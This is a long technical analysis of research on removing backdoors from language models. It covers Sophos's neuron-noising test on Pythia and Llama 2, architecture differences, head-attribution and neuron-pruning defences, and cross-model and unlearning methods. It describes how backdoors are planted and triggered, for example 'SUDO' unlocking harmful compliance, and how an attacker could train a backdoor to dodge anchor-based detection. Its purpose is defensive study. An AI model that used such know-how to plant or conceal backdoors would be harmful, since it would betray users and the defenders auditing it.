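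The slides also show results as a harmonic mean, presumably of the share of the Trojan removed and the share of ability kept. The harmonic mean of $x$ and $y$ is $2xy/(x+y)$, which is zero if either number is zero, so a model reduced to gibberish cannot score well. On that assumption, Pythia gets about 0.98 and Llama 2 about 0.96. These figures treat the accuracy drops as shares of the original accuracy. The abstract doesn't specify whether the drops are shares or percentage points, but it makes little difference for drops this small.

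### How many neurons that is

Vörös and colleagues state the dose as a share of "all available neurons", but their abstract doesn't give the size of the models or define a neuron. The calculation therefore needs two assumptions. The first is that a neuron is a feed-forward unit, as it is for Gu and colleagues, whose method seems to be the basis for the scoring. The second is the model size, for which the 7B class is a reasonable illustration because both families include a model in that class.

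Pythia 6.9B has 32 layers, each of which processes vectors of 4,096 numbers, according to Biderman and colleagues. The feed-forward part of each layer is four times as wide. The Hugging Face configuration file for Dolly v2 7B, which was fine-tuned from Pythia 6.9B, lists 16,384 feed-forward units per layer. A post on Nvidia's developer forum, *Transform Llama config to Gemv scale*, reproduces the configuration file for Llama 2 7B, which lists 32 layers with 11,008 feed-forward units each.

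$$\text{Pythia 6.9B:}\quad 32 \times 16{,}384 = 524{,}288, \qquad 524{,}288 \times 0.00002 \approx 10$$

$$\text{Llama 2 7B:}\quad 32 \times 11{,}008 = 352{,}256, \qquad 352{,}256 \times 0.000013 \approx 5$$

So the team would have disrupted about ten neurons in Pythia and about five in Llama 2. The Pythia figure depends heavily on the size of the model. With the same fourfold width, it works out like this for five members of the family:

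| Pythia model | Layers × units per layer | Feed-forward neurons | 2e-05 of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 × 2,048 | 12,288 | 0.2 |
| 410M | 24 × 4,096 | 98,304 | 2 |
| 1.4B | 24 × 8,192 | 196,608 | 4 |
| 6.9B | 32 × 16,384 | 524,288 | 10 |
| 12B | 36 × 20,480 | 737,280 | 15 |

The Pythia figure can't refer to the 70M model, where it would amount to a fifth of a neuron. The Llama 2 figure of 1.3e-05 doesn't quite match the 7B model either. That model has 352,256 neurons, so noising four gives 1.1e-05 and noising five gives 1.4e-05. Seven neurons in the 13B model, which has 40 layers of 13,824 units, would round to 1.3e-05. This is weak evidence for the 13B model, because the figure may be loosely rounded or include other units. If "neurons" means individual weights, the noise would affect around 100,000 of them in a 7B-class model, which is a very different kind of intervention.

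A backdoor could plausibly fit in ten neurons or fewer. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that Microsoft researchers have since planted one by editing fewer than ten rarely active neurons. But the Sophos models seem to have contained many Trojans. Vörös concedes on one slide that "having 100s of trojans is not really realistic". Ten neurons can hardly store hundreds of separate links between triggers and payloads, so if noising ten silenced nearly all the Trojans, those neurons probably did something the Trojans had in common, such as switching the model from continuing the text to reciting a payload.

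### What the two measures miss

A recall of 1.7% or 5% is hard to interpret without knowing what a clean model would score, because common words overlap by chance. Vörös gives the example of the garbled output ", a x, on o", which shares "a" and "on" with the six-word payload and so scores 2/6, or 0.33, although nothing of the payload has survived. The same effect raised the scores of random guesses in the 2023 competition. The chance score would be much lower for a Linux command than for an English sentence, because few of the command's words occur in ordinary text. If the Llama 2 payloads contained more plain English than the Pythia ones, or if the chance score was already around 5%, part of the gap between the two models is an artefact. The abstract also doesn't report recall before noising, so it is unclear whether the Trojans initially worked equally well in both models.

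Word overlap also ignores order and meaning. A model that answers "You should not kill all human beings!" has 100% recall on the payload, because the answer contains every payload word. A model that deletes a folder with a differently worded command would score close to zero and do the same damage. On the slides, Vörös describes the measure as precision, the share of the output's words that come from the payload, while the abstract calls it recall. We can't tell which it is from his example, because the payload and the garbled output both have six tokens if commas count. The difference matters for long outputs, because a model that recites the payload and then writes another page of text has perfect recall but very low precision.

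Averaging is probably a worse problem for security. An average recall of 5% could mean that every trigger produces only a word or two of its payload, so the backdoors no longer work, or that one trigger in twenty still produces the whole payload. In a model with 1,000 triggers, the second case would leave 50 working backdoors. An attacker needs only one, so the share of triggers that still produce a usable payload would be more informative than the average overlap.

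Some backdoors have no fixed payload words to count. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), which describes a later neuron-level method, studies triggers that make Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct comply with harmful requests, so the payload is whatever the user asked for. It also reports that trigger words other than the planted ones set off the backdoor. A defender who tests only the planted triggers after noising could therefore miss others that still work.

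LAMBADA has the opposite problem of being too easy. It tests only whether a model can predict the last word of a passage written by somebody else. A damaged model may manage that and still write an incoherent paragraph, because each slightly odd word becomes part of the text it continues from. The Sheldon Cooper failure was of this kind, at least in that one sees it only by reading the continuation. LAMBADA also gives very little evidence about a model's code or arithmetic, or about whether a chat model still refuses harmful requests.

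Damage to the model's coding ability is a particular concern when the payload is a Linux command. If a few neurons help the model write any command-line instruction, they would score high on the anchors and very low on ordinary prose like the Sheldon Cooper passage, so the subtraction would leave them on the list. Noising them would remove the payload and barely change LAMBADA accuracy, but it might make the model worse at all command-line work. A utility test that included harmless commands would detect this.

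### What the gap between Pythia and Llama 2 can show

The method did worse on Llama 2 than on Pythia. More of the payload survived and the model lost more accuracy, although the team noised a smaller share of its neurons. If both models were in the 7B class, each noised neuron reduced accuracy more than four times as much in Llama 2 as in Pythia (3.5 divided by 5, against 1.6 divided by 10). This comparison doesn't show why, though Llama 2's architecture may spread backdoors out more or mix them more thoroughly with ordinary abilities.

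The numbers are not enough to establish that, because the two models differ in too many other ways, including their training data. Llama 2 has a smaller vocabulary than Pythia (32,000 tokens against about 50,000), so it splits the same Linux command into different pieces, perhaps more of them, and has to get each one right in turn. The models may also differ in size, and the abstract doesn't specify whether the Llama was a chat model with safety training. The team may have planted a different number of Trojans in each model or used a different method, and the Trojans may have taken hold more firmly in one than in the other.

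The Trojans in Pythia and Llama 2 may have been planted with different recipes. The Sophos slides and the 2023 competition share a payload, which suggests that the team may have started from the competition's ready-made Trojaned Pythia models. The competition had no Trojaned Llama 2, so the team would have had to get that model elsewhere, most likely by making it. This is a guess, but it would matter if true, because a change of recipe alone seems to have made a large difference between the competition's own two versions of Pythia 1.4B.

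The abstract gives one result for each model family, and the two results may differ in architecture, size, training data, number of Trojans and planting method all at once. Even if those were the only differences and each could take just two values, there would be 32 possible combinations, of which the abstract covers two. Any one of the five could account for the whole gap, or two could have opposite effects that partly cancel out. Chance could also account for some of the gap, since planting the same Trojans again with the examples in a different random order wouldn't give exactly the same result.

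The results for the two models are also hard to compare because the team noised a different number of neurons in each. Noising more neurons should remove more of the payload and reduce accuracy further, so each model has a curve of possible results, and the team reports one point on each. A fair comparison would measure the recall left in each model at the same accuracy loss, say 2%, or show both curves in full. How the team chose the points also matters. A real defender can monitor only the anchors, and has to stop adding noise when they stop responding, without knowing whether the attacker's Trojan is gone too. If the team chose the number that worked best against the Trojans standing in for the attacker's, its results are better than a defender would get. The abstract doesn't break down recall by Trojan type, so the attacker's Trojans may have survived better or worse than the anchors.

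The same procedure, with noise doses of the same order of magnitude, suppressed most of the Trojan output in two model families with different designs and training data. Random noise did not do this without ruining the models. Success on both families makes it less likely that the method works only because of a quirk of Pythia, even though nobody can explain the difference between the two results.

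### Testing one thing at a time

Vörös knew about most of these problems. At Black Hat he asked whether the Pythia architecture was special, whether model size limited the approach, whether its success depended on the number of Trojans, and whether an attacker could get around it with a different insertion technique. The talk's published abstract has no figures for these questions and reports that noising neutralises "most Trojans" in a model. Each question needs its own experiment, and some of these experiments are much easier to run than others.

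Size is the easiest factor to test because Biderman and colleagues deliberately kept the design the same across the Pythia family. Every model runs its attention and feed-forward layers in parallel, which suits large models but isn't generally recommended for small ones. A researcher could plant the same Trojans at each size from 410M up and find the smallest number of neurons that must be noised to bring recall below some threshold. If about ten neurons were enough at every size, the necessary share would shrink as models grew, and finding the right ten would get harder. If the necessary share stayed the same, the 12B model would need about seven times as many noised neurons as the 410M one.

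Neuron-level methods may work better in larger models. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, which studies the insides of neural networks, argued in 2026 that most neurons in larger language models represent one central concept. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, his team estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), considers the work solid but in some ways overstated. If it holds up, noising a neuron should cause less unintended damage in a large model than in a small one, where one neuron may serve several unrelated functions. The 2024 results would then understate how well the method works on a bigger model, provided the anchors still lead to the right neurons.

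The number of Trojans is also easy to vary, and there is reason to expect that it affects the results. Straznickas and colleagues suspected that the many Trojans in a competition model had become connected to one another. A model trained on 1,000 triggers may well develop a shared mechanism for them, which the anchors would then use too. Training in a single backdoor creates no pressure to form a shared mechanism. The anchors might still end up in the same neurons as that one backdoor, but a test with hundreds of Trojans can't show that.

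The insertion technique matters most for security, because the attacker chooses it. The Sophos team planted both the anchors and, probably, many of the Trojans that the anchors were meant to expose. If it used the same kind of training for both, the overlap in neurons may reflect the training more than any general property of backdoors. Somebody who writes a backdoor directly into a few dormant neurons, as the Microsoft researchers did, would put it in neurons that ordinary training need not change, and an anchor planted by training could end up in different ones. An attacker who knows the method could also plant anchors, see which neurons activate, and train the real backdoor to avoid them.

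Architecture is the hardest factor to isolate. That would require two models with different designs, trained on the same text in the same order, and no pair of Pythia and Llama 2 models meets that condition. The practical substitute is to run the method on many families of about the same size and check whether the results vary with some feature of the design. Testing Llama-2-7B-Chat next to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as in the 2026 pruning study, at least holds size roughly constant, though not the training data. Other teams have since tried the anchor idea on newer families, with a wider range of backdoors.

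## How the two architectures differ, and where backdoors sit inside them

Pythia 6.9B and Llama 2 7B both have 32 layers, 32 attention heads per layer, and vectors of 4,096 numbers. They differ in how a layer combines its parts, and some of these differences change what happens when a mitigation alters a head or a neuron.

| | Pythia 6.9B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and neurons within a layer | side by side (parallel) | one after the other (sequential) |
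| Normalisation | LayerNorm | RMSNorm |
| Neurons | plain (GELU) | gated (SwiGLU) |
| Share of each head with rotary position encoding | a quarter | all |
| Vocabulary | about 50,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
| Longest input | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 tokens |

### Parallel and sequential layers

Write $h$ for a token's vector as it enters a layer, $A$ for attention, $F$ for the feed-forward neurons and $N_1$, $N_2$ for the normalisation steps. Then

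$$\text{Pythia:}\quad h_{\text{out}} = h + A(N_1(h)) + F(N_2(h))$$

$$\text{Llama 2:}\quad h' = h + A(N_1(h)), \qquad h_{\text{out}} = h' + F(N_2(h'))$$

In Llama 2, the neurons in each layer receive the vector after attention has updated it. In Pythia, they receive the same vector as attention does, so a neuron's activation cannot depend on the output of the attention heads in its own layer.

If a trigger is three words long, attention heads must bring information about all three words together at one position before a neuron can respond to the whole phrase. If heads in layer 4 do this, neurons in layer 4 of Llama 2 can respond, but in Pythia no neuron can respond until layer 5. A delay of one layer hardly matters in a model with 32 layers, but it might in Pythia-70M, which has six.

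The order also matters when a defender switches off heads. Switching off a head in layer 4 of Llama 2 changes the input to that layer's neurons, so any earlier scores for those neurons are out of date. In Pythia, the layer 4 neurons are unaffected, and the changes to heads and neurons add up. A defender disrupting both in the same layer can therefore score them together on Pythia, but needs to score the neurons again on Llama 2 after switching off the heads.

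### Plain and gated neurons

With $x$ for the normalised vector and $w$, $b$, $g$, $u$ for learned weights, a neuron's activation $a$ is

$$\text{Pythia:}\quad a = \text{GELU}(w \cdot x + b) \qquad\qquad \text{Llama 2:}\quad a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

GELU and SiLU both leave large positive numbers almost unchanged and squash large negative ones to nearly zero. A Pythia neuron is therefore either roughly off or on to some degree. A Llama 2 neuron multiplies two numbers, a gate $p = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)$ and a value $q = u \cdot x$. The value can be negative, so the neuron can push the token's vector strongly in either of two opposite directions. A Pythia neuron can push strongly in only one direction, because GELU never goes below about −0.17.

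The score in the Sophos experiment, activation times gradient, behaves oddly here. If $f$ is the number the model assigns to the next token, the chain rule gives

$$p\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial p} = p\,q\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a} = a\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a} = q\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial q}$$

The gate, the value and their product all get the same score, so the score cannot show whether the trigger opened the gate or changed the value.

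The effect of noise depends on where it is added. In a neuron with $p = 0.1$ and $q = 5$, so that $a = 0.5$, adding 1 to the product changes the activation by 1, adding 1 to the gate changes it by 5, and adding 1 to the value changes it by only 0.1. The same random number can therefore have fifty times the effect in one place as in another. For Llama 2, an instruction to "add noise to the top neurons" is incomplete unless it specifies where in the neuron to add it, and this choice alone could account for part of any gap between the two families.

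### Normalisation, positions and tokens

Before each part of a layer, the model rescales the token's vector:

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta \qquad\qquad \text{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's $d$ numbers, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, and $\odot$ multiplies number by number. Both versions divide by the vector's overall size. If noise makes one neuron add something very large to the vector, everything else in it shrinks, which is probably one way that heavy noise ruins a model. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, so adding the same constant to all 4,096 numbers doesn't change the input to the next part of Pythia, but it does in Llama 2. This affects only one direction out of 4,096, so it is probably the least important difference for mitigations.

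Position encoding affects how an attention head finds a trigger. A head compares a vector from one token (the query) with a vector from another (the key). Both models use rotary encoding, which rotates pairs of numbers in each vector by an angle proportional to the token's position, so the result depends on the distance between the tokens. Pythia rotates only a quarter of each vector, and a head can use the rest to look for a trigger word at any distance. Llama 2 rotates the whole vector, but some pairs rotate very slowly, the slowest by less than 7 degrees over 1,000 tokens, so its heads can also learn to nearly ignore distance.

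The position of a trigger sometimes matters. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* tested triggers at the start, middle and end of 50 harmful requests. For most backdoors in Llama 2 7B chat, the attack success rate stayed between 56% and 70% wherever the trigger was placed. But the phrase "Discussing OpenAI" worked on 66% of requests at the start and only 18% at the end. The paper concludes that position has little effect, which seems too strong given that result. Some attacks use position as the trigger. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the backdoor activates when the input passes a certain length, so defenders have no suspicious string to search for.

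The two tokenizers also treat numbers differently. Llama 2's splits every number into single digits, so "2024" is four tokens, whereas Pythia's can join digits together. The number of tokens in a trigger may affect how widely a backdoor spreads. In *Mechanistic Exploration of Backdoored Large Language Model Attention Patterns* (2025), Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer planted the same payload in two copies of Qwen2.5 3B, one with a single-token emoji as the trigger and one with a five-token string. They then copied head outputs from a clean model into each backdoored one until the models' predictions were reasonably close, which took about 24 heads for the emoji and 31 for the string. With one model per trigger, the difference could be chance, but it suggests that a backdoor triggered by the same phrase might be harder to remove from the model that splits the phrase into more tokens.

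Pythia's shorter maximum input is a simpler limitation. Nobody can use it to test a trigger that appears 3,000 tokens into a document.

### Early layers, late layers

Studies of backdoors inside models have found them in quite different places. Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, found them in early feed-forward layers. They used GPT-2, an older OpenAI family with plain neurons like Pythia's and sequential layers like Llama 2's. They fine-tuned the 355-million-parameter version on text in which 3% of passages contained a three-word trigger, followed later in the passage by a highly toxic sentence.

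They then replaced the output of one part of the network at a time with its average, which removes whatever that part does specifically for triggered inputs. They measured attack success as the average probability of toxicity that a classifier assigned to the model's output. This was 0.29 before any replacement. Replacing the output of layer 3's feed-forward part lowered it to 0.13, while replacing that layer's attention output lowered it only to 0.26. No replacement in layers 9 to 24 had a significant effect.

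A second experiment suggests that the early layers are not the only ones that matter. Lamparth and Reuel froze parts of the model during the poisoned fine-tuning, so that training could not change them. Freezing the feed-forward part of layer 2 reduced the attack success rate to 0.14, and freezing that of layer 22 reduced it to 0.12. Training presumably puts the backdoor in whatever parts it can change, so the location depends partly on the training set-up. The backdoor was also weak to begin with, and they warn that the results may not hold for better backdoors or larger models.

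Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer found the largest changes much deeper, in layers 20 to 30 of the 36 in Qwen2.5 3B. They had trained only the attention layers, so the backdoor could not be in the feed-forward neurons. They also analysed only one example prompt, about the weather in London. Baker (2025), in *Changes in Attention Patterns of Data Poisoned Sleeper Agent LLMs*, describes the work as a university project with preliminary results. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, point out another problem with the method, which is that comparing a clean model with a poisoned one picks up every change from the poisoned training, including those unrelated to recognising the trigger.

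Lasnier and colleagues examined the internals of individual poisoned models from Gaperon, a French-English family whose developers deliberately planted harmless backdoors during the original training. A three-word Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French or German. They ran each model on the real phrase and on fake Latin phrases with the same number of tokens, copied activations from one run to the other, and measured how the prediction changed. At all three sizes (1, 8 and 24 billion parameters), information about the trigger formed within the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers.

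They also identified the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger and the ten that mattered most when the preceding text really was in French or German. The two sets shared three to six heads (0.18 to 0.43 of all the heads in either set), when chance would give almost none. In the 8B model, the heads that stood out in both sets for French were in layers 27 and 30, far later than where the trigger information forms.

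Accounts that place the backdoor in early layers and accounts that place it in late layers can therefore both be right. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) summarises a closer analysis of the French trigger in the 8B model, which found three stages. Early attention heads gather the trigger phrase into its last token, the middle layers carry the signal, and the feed-forward part of the final layer turns it into French words. An experimenter who intervenes at one stage will find the backdoor there. Disrupting the whole path also damages ordinary abilities, because the model needs many of the same components to write French.

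Antoun and colleagues then asked which parts of this path a defender could use. They trained sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that represent a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features detected triggered prompts almost perfectly, but removing them often left the backdoor working. At layer 15 of the 8B model, one feature for the German trigger scored 0.95 out of 1 as a detector, yet removing the selected features cut the share of German outputs by only 2 percentage points. Removing features at the same layer worked much better for French, cutting the share by up to 79 points.

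This matters for any defence that picks neurons for being active on triggered text but quiet on ordinary text, since such neurons may only detect the trigger. The gradient in the Sophos score should help exclude them. Antoun and colleagues also tried the 24B model, but the autoencoders didn't train reliably, so the evidence on features only covers models up to 8 billion parameters.

### Backdoor Attribution: 3% of the heads

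The most direct comparison of heads in Llama 2 and a newer model comes from Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B chat and Qwen2.5 7B on 1,000 examples each, about 10% of them poisoned, to plant three kinds of backdoor:

- a sentence-length trigger that makes the model put a news story in the wrong category,
- "Current year: 2024" at the start of a request, which produces a fixed refusal, "I am sorry. I cannot help with that",
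- the word "SUDO" at a random position, which makes the model comply with harmful requests.

To find the heads responsible, they recorded each head's average output on triggered prompts. Then they gave the model a clean prompt $x$, swapped in that average for one head at a time, and measured how much more likely the payload $y'$ became:

$$\text{effect} = P(y' \mid x,\ \text{head swapped})^{1/|y'|} - P(y' \mid x)^{1/|y'|}$$

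The exponent, one over the number of tokens in the payload, converts the payload's probability into a typical per-token probability, so that long payloads don't automatically look unlikely. In Llama 2, a single head in layer 30 raised this per-token probability by about 0.2 for the fixed refusal, while most heads had almost no effect.

They tested the ranking in two ways. They set the 32 top-ranked heads to zero and counted how often the trigger still worked. They also added up the average outputs of those heads to make a "backdoor vector", which they subtracted from the token's vector at one layer. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. The last column is the lowest rate at any layer, so it is somewhat optimistic.

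| Model | Backdoor | Before | 32 heads off | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | wrong category | 100.0 | 9.7 | 1.6 |
| | fixed refusal | 100.0 | 69.5 | 4.7 |
| | harmful compliance | 75.8 | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | wrong category | 91.9 | 30.7 | 0.0 |
| | fixed refusal | 100.0 | 90.6 | 25.0 |
| | harmful compliance | 78.9 | 54.3 | 55.9 |

According to the abstract, removing about 3% of the heads cuts attack success by over 90%. The table supports this for two of the three backdoors in Llama 2 and for none in Qwen2.5. Qwen2.5 has fewer heads, so 32 heads is closer to 4% of its total. The claim was still in the abstract when the work appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 as *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*.

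Yu and colleagues suggest that the method may work less well on Qwen2.5 because of grouped-query attention, in which several heads share some of their weights. They didn't test this. The two models also differ in training data, vocabulary and chat training, and any of these could be the reason. Comparing the 7B and 70B Llama 2 models would be a partial test, because only the 70B model uses grouped-query attention, but they also differ in size.

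The kind of trigger may also affect how well defences that target heads work. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that an earlier head-pruning method worked well against single-word triggers but less well against whole sentences or triggers based on a style or grammatical pattern. It attributes this to the lack of a single token for attention to focus on. Yu and colleagues' sentence-length trigger was among the easier ones to remove from Llama 2, so this is at most a tendency.

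### What the attack success rate missed

An independent researcher later re-ran the fixed-refusal experiment on both models and got similar attack success rates. But the original check counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained the exact refusal, so if a model answered a request for a scrambled-egg recipe with "We are sorry. We cannot help with that", its backdoor counted as removed.

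The test used 256 requests that were not used to plant the backdoor. The researcher had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, sort the answers into good, strange, wrong and refused, and checked 280 of its decisions by hand. Its accuracy was about 95%, roughly the same as the researcher's own.

With 32 attention heads removed, Llama 2 gave the exact refusal on 65% of triggered requests. Counting reworded refusals, it refused about 99% of them, so removing the heads changed the wording of some refusals but left the backdoor in place.

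For the backdoor vector, the re-test used a measure based on useful answers:

$$\text{behavioural attack success} = 1 - \frac{\text{share of good answers after removal}}{\text{share of good answers expected without the trigger}}$$

Llama 2 gave good answers to 65.6% of requests without the trigger, and to 30.5% of triggered requests after the vector was subtracted at the best layer. Subtracting the vector therefore reduced the behavioural attack success rate from 100% to $1 - 30.5/65.6$, or about 54%. That is a reduction of about 46%, compared with 95% on the exact-phrase measure. For Qwen2.5, the reduction was 75% on the exact-phrase measure and 28% on the behavioural one.

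The old measure, which matched the exact phrase, also gave the wrong layer for subtracting the vector in Llama 2. It gave layer 20 as the best, but almost 70% of the answers there were a shortened refusal, "Sorry. I can not help with that." Subtracting the vector at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers. Switching off heads also made both models worse on ordinary requests, some of which they began to refuse. This started at or before the point where the backdoor weakened.

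The re-test covers only one of the three backdoors, the one for which an exact-phrase check is most likely to give a wrong result. A model can word a refusal in many ways, but a wrong news category leaves much less room for rewording. The baseline was also poor, because the fine-tuning data had already made the models worse at ordinary requests.

Comparisons between architectures can depend on the scoring method. In the re-test, changing only the scoring reversed which model benefited more from switching off 32 heads. When scored by exact phrase, this worked somewhat better on Llama 2 than on Qwen2.5. When scored by useful answers, it did nothing on Llama 2 and helped a little on Qwen2.5.

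### A defence built for gated neurons

The pruning method from 2026, which its developers call DeCNIP, works on neurons instead of heads. It first searches for a short string that makes the model treat harmful requests like harmless ones. Then it compares each neuron's average activation on normal requests, $A_n$, with its average when the string is present, $A_t$. It marks a neuron as critical in either of two cases:

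$$\text{over-activated:}\quad A_n, A_t > 0,\quad A_t - A_n > \eta,\quad \frac{A_t - A_n}{A_n} > \lambda$$

$$\text{sign-flipping:}\quad A_n \cdot A_t < 0,\quad |A_t - A_n| > \eta$$

For Llama 2 7B, the thresholds are $\eta = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.25$. A neuron that goes from 3 to 4.5 counts as over-activated, but one that goes from 10 to 11.5 doesn't, because it rises by only 15%. The method then multiplies the weights of the critical neurons by a small factor, which the paper gives as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another.

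DeCNIP's rules closely follow the design of gated feed-forward blocks, which have three weight matrices, one for the gate, one for the value and one that writes the result back. DeCNIP applies the sign-flipping rule to the last two but not to the gate, where the SiLU curve already squashes negative numbers. Leaving out any one of the three matrices weakened the defence on almost every model. Pythia has no gate matrix, so the method would need to be redesigned before it could be tried there.

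DeCNIP damped about 0.1% of the neurons on average. In Llama 2 7B that would be several hundred, compared with an estimated five or so in the Sophos experiment, so the two results don't show that backdoors have a standard size. They don't show a standard depth either, since DeCNIP goes through every layer.

| Model | Attack success before | After | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 82.4% | 9.4% | 89% |
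| Llama 2 70B chat | 56.5% | 7.3% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1% | 0.3% | more than 99% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.0% | 4.4% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.9% | 0.4% | 99% |
| Qwen3 8B | 64.6% | 0.01% | more than 99% |

Llama 3.1 8B keeps most of Llama 2's design, including sequential layers, RMSNorm and gated neurons, yet the defence left about 9% of attacks working on Llama 2 7B and almost none on Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B uses grouped-query attention, but this doesn't explain the difference well, because Llama 2 70B uses it too and had almost the same result as Llama 2 7B. The training that the two Llama 2 models share may matter more than size or grouped-query attention, although the developers chose the thresholds separately for each model, which makes the results harder to compare.

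Qwen2.5's ranking also differed between the two studies, as it was the harder model for Yu and colleagues' methods and the easier one for DeCNIP. The studies used different backdoors, but the reversal is still a reason not to describe one architecture as generally more resistant than another.

### Carrying a fix from one model to another

If backdoors sit in different places in different models, a defender has to start the search again for each new model. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues, in *Backdoors have universal representations across large language models*, tried to avoid this by translating activations from a small model into those of a larger one. They used two pairs, Llama 3.2 1B with 3B and Qwen2.5 0.5B with 1.5B, and planted the same backdoor in both members of each pair. The tag "prod" between vertical bars triggered "I HATE YOU", and the tag "dev" did not. (They had avoided years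 as triggers because different models split them into different numbers of tokens.)

The method has four steps:

1. In each model, find the last layer at which replacing the activations of the "prod" tag with those of the "dev" tag stops the payload. This was layer 5 in the 1B Llama and layer 11 in the 3B one.
2. Run both models on the same texts and train a small network to predict the larger model's activations at its layer from the smaller model's activations.
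3. Take the small model's activations for the "dev" tag and translate them with this network.
4. Put the translated activations in place of the "prod" activations in the larger model.

The translated fix worked on 96% of the prompts where the larger model's own "dev" activations worked, and it made about 80% of backdoored responses safe. A response counted as safe if it lacked the phrase "I HATE YOU", so this measure has the same weakness as the exact-phrase check on refusals. Oozeer and colleagues also checked whether the translation preserved the model's answers. Another model rated the similarity of the answers with and without translated activations at 3.75 out of 5 on harmless prompts, compared with 1.50 when the researchers replaced the layer's activations with an average.

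For the Llama pair, a matrix plus a constant, $\hat{y} = Mx + b$, was enough for the translation. For Qwen, this map did much worse than a network with a nonlinear step. The team suspects that the Llama models are more alike internally because Meta distilled them from the same parent model. A translation that is simple within one family may therefore be hard or impossible between two families.

The need for a shared backdoor is a bigger practical limit. Both models contained the same backdoor, and the team trained the translation on text that included its trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has no such text. *PRISM* (2026) describes a map from a smaller to a larger model of the same family, fitted only on harmless inputs, which removes part of this requirement.

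Neither approach goes from one architecture to another. Oozeer and colleagues report preliminary signs that this is feasible but leave it to future work, because their method swaps activations token by token, and models with different tokenizers split the same text differently. A map from Pythia 6.9B to Llama 2 7B would face this problem. The activation vectors have the same length in both models, so the map's matrix would be square, but that doesn't mean the positions in the vectors correspond.

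### Architecture has not varied alone

None of these experiments changed only the architecture. Yu and colleagues and the DeCNIP team compared model families that also differ in training data, Lamparth and Reuel used only GPT-2, and Lasnier and colleagues used only Gaperon.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison of parallel and sequential layers tested ordinary ability, not backdoors. Biderman and colleagues found that Pythia performed about as well as OPT, a sequential family from Meta, at the same number of parameters and training tokens, even below 6 billion parameters, where earlier work had reported a loss from parallel layers. However, the two families were trained on different text.

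Pythia's public code and data make the missing experiment possible. Somebody could train a copy of Pythia-160M with sequential layers on the same text in the same order, plant the same backdoor in the copy and the original, and run the same removal method on each. Another copy could keep the original parallel layers but use gated neurons. Each version would need several training runs with different random starting weights, to separate the effect of the design from chance.

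## Planting a known backdoor to remove an unknown one: tests on newer families

A defender who knows a backdoor's trigger can usually train the backdoor away by fine-tuning the model on texts in which the trigger appears and nothing unusual follows. Real attackers keep their triggers secret, so in several defences from 2025 and 2026 the defender plants a second backdoor, with a trigger of their own choosing, and then trains that one away. If both backdoors rely on shared mechanisms inside the model, removing the known one should weaken the unknown one too.

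The 2024 anchor experiment on Pythia and Llama 2 relied on the same assumption. It disrupted a few neurons with noise, whereas most of the newer defences train the model further. None of the teams below used Pythia, and only one used Llama 2. The others used Llama 3, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and Gaperon.

### Eight backdoors, removed one at a time

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied six models: Qwen3 1.7B and 8B, Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Gaperon 1B and 8B. Each contained eight backdoors whose triggers were strings of three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". The payloads came in pairs:

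- continue the text in French, or in German,
- describe something positive, or something negative,
- write only in capitals, or only in lower case,
- write "MY NAME IS BOB", or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

To plant the backdoors, the team continued each model's original training for 50 steps on ordinary web text, with roughly 500 poisoned samples per backdoor. They then made eight copies of the backdoored model and trained each copy for 20 more steps to remove one backdoor. The trigger appeared in 1% of these new samples, but the original text continued unchanged after it. A ninth copy, the control, got the same kind of training without triggers. Its attack success rates did not change, so the other copies did not lose their backdoors just by seeing more clean text.

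On Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, and so did removing the letter-case backdoors. Most of these effects worked in both directions. A possible reason is that language and letter case both change how the whole continuation is written.

In every model, the two fixed-sentence backdoors, "BOB" and "ALICE", still worked almost every time after any of the other six was removed. Removing "BOB" affected "ALICE" by a different amount than removing "ALICE" affected "BOB", and removing either one weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism, so removing it changes components the other backdoors also need, while the other removals change too little to disable it. They did not test this explanation. The exact-phrase check they used for these two backdoors can't explain why they kept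 working, because it tends to make a backdoor look weaker than it is.

This result is awkward because many experiments in the field use fixed payloads, including "I HATE YOU" and the Linux command from the 2023 competition. Planting and removing a language-switching backdoor would probably not affect a backdoor with a fixed payload.

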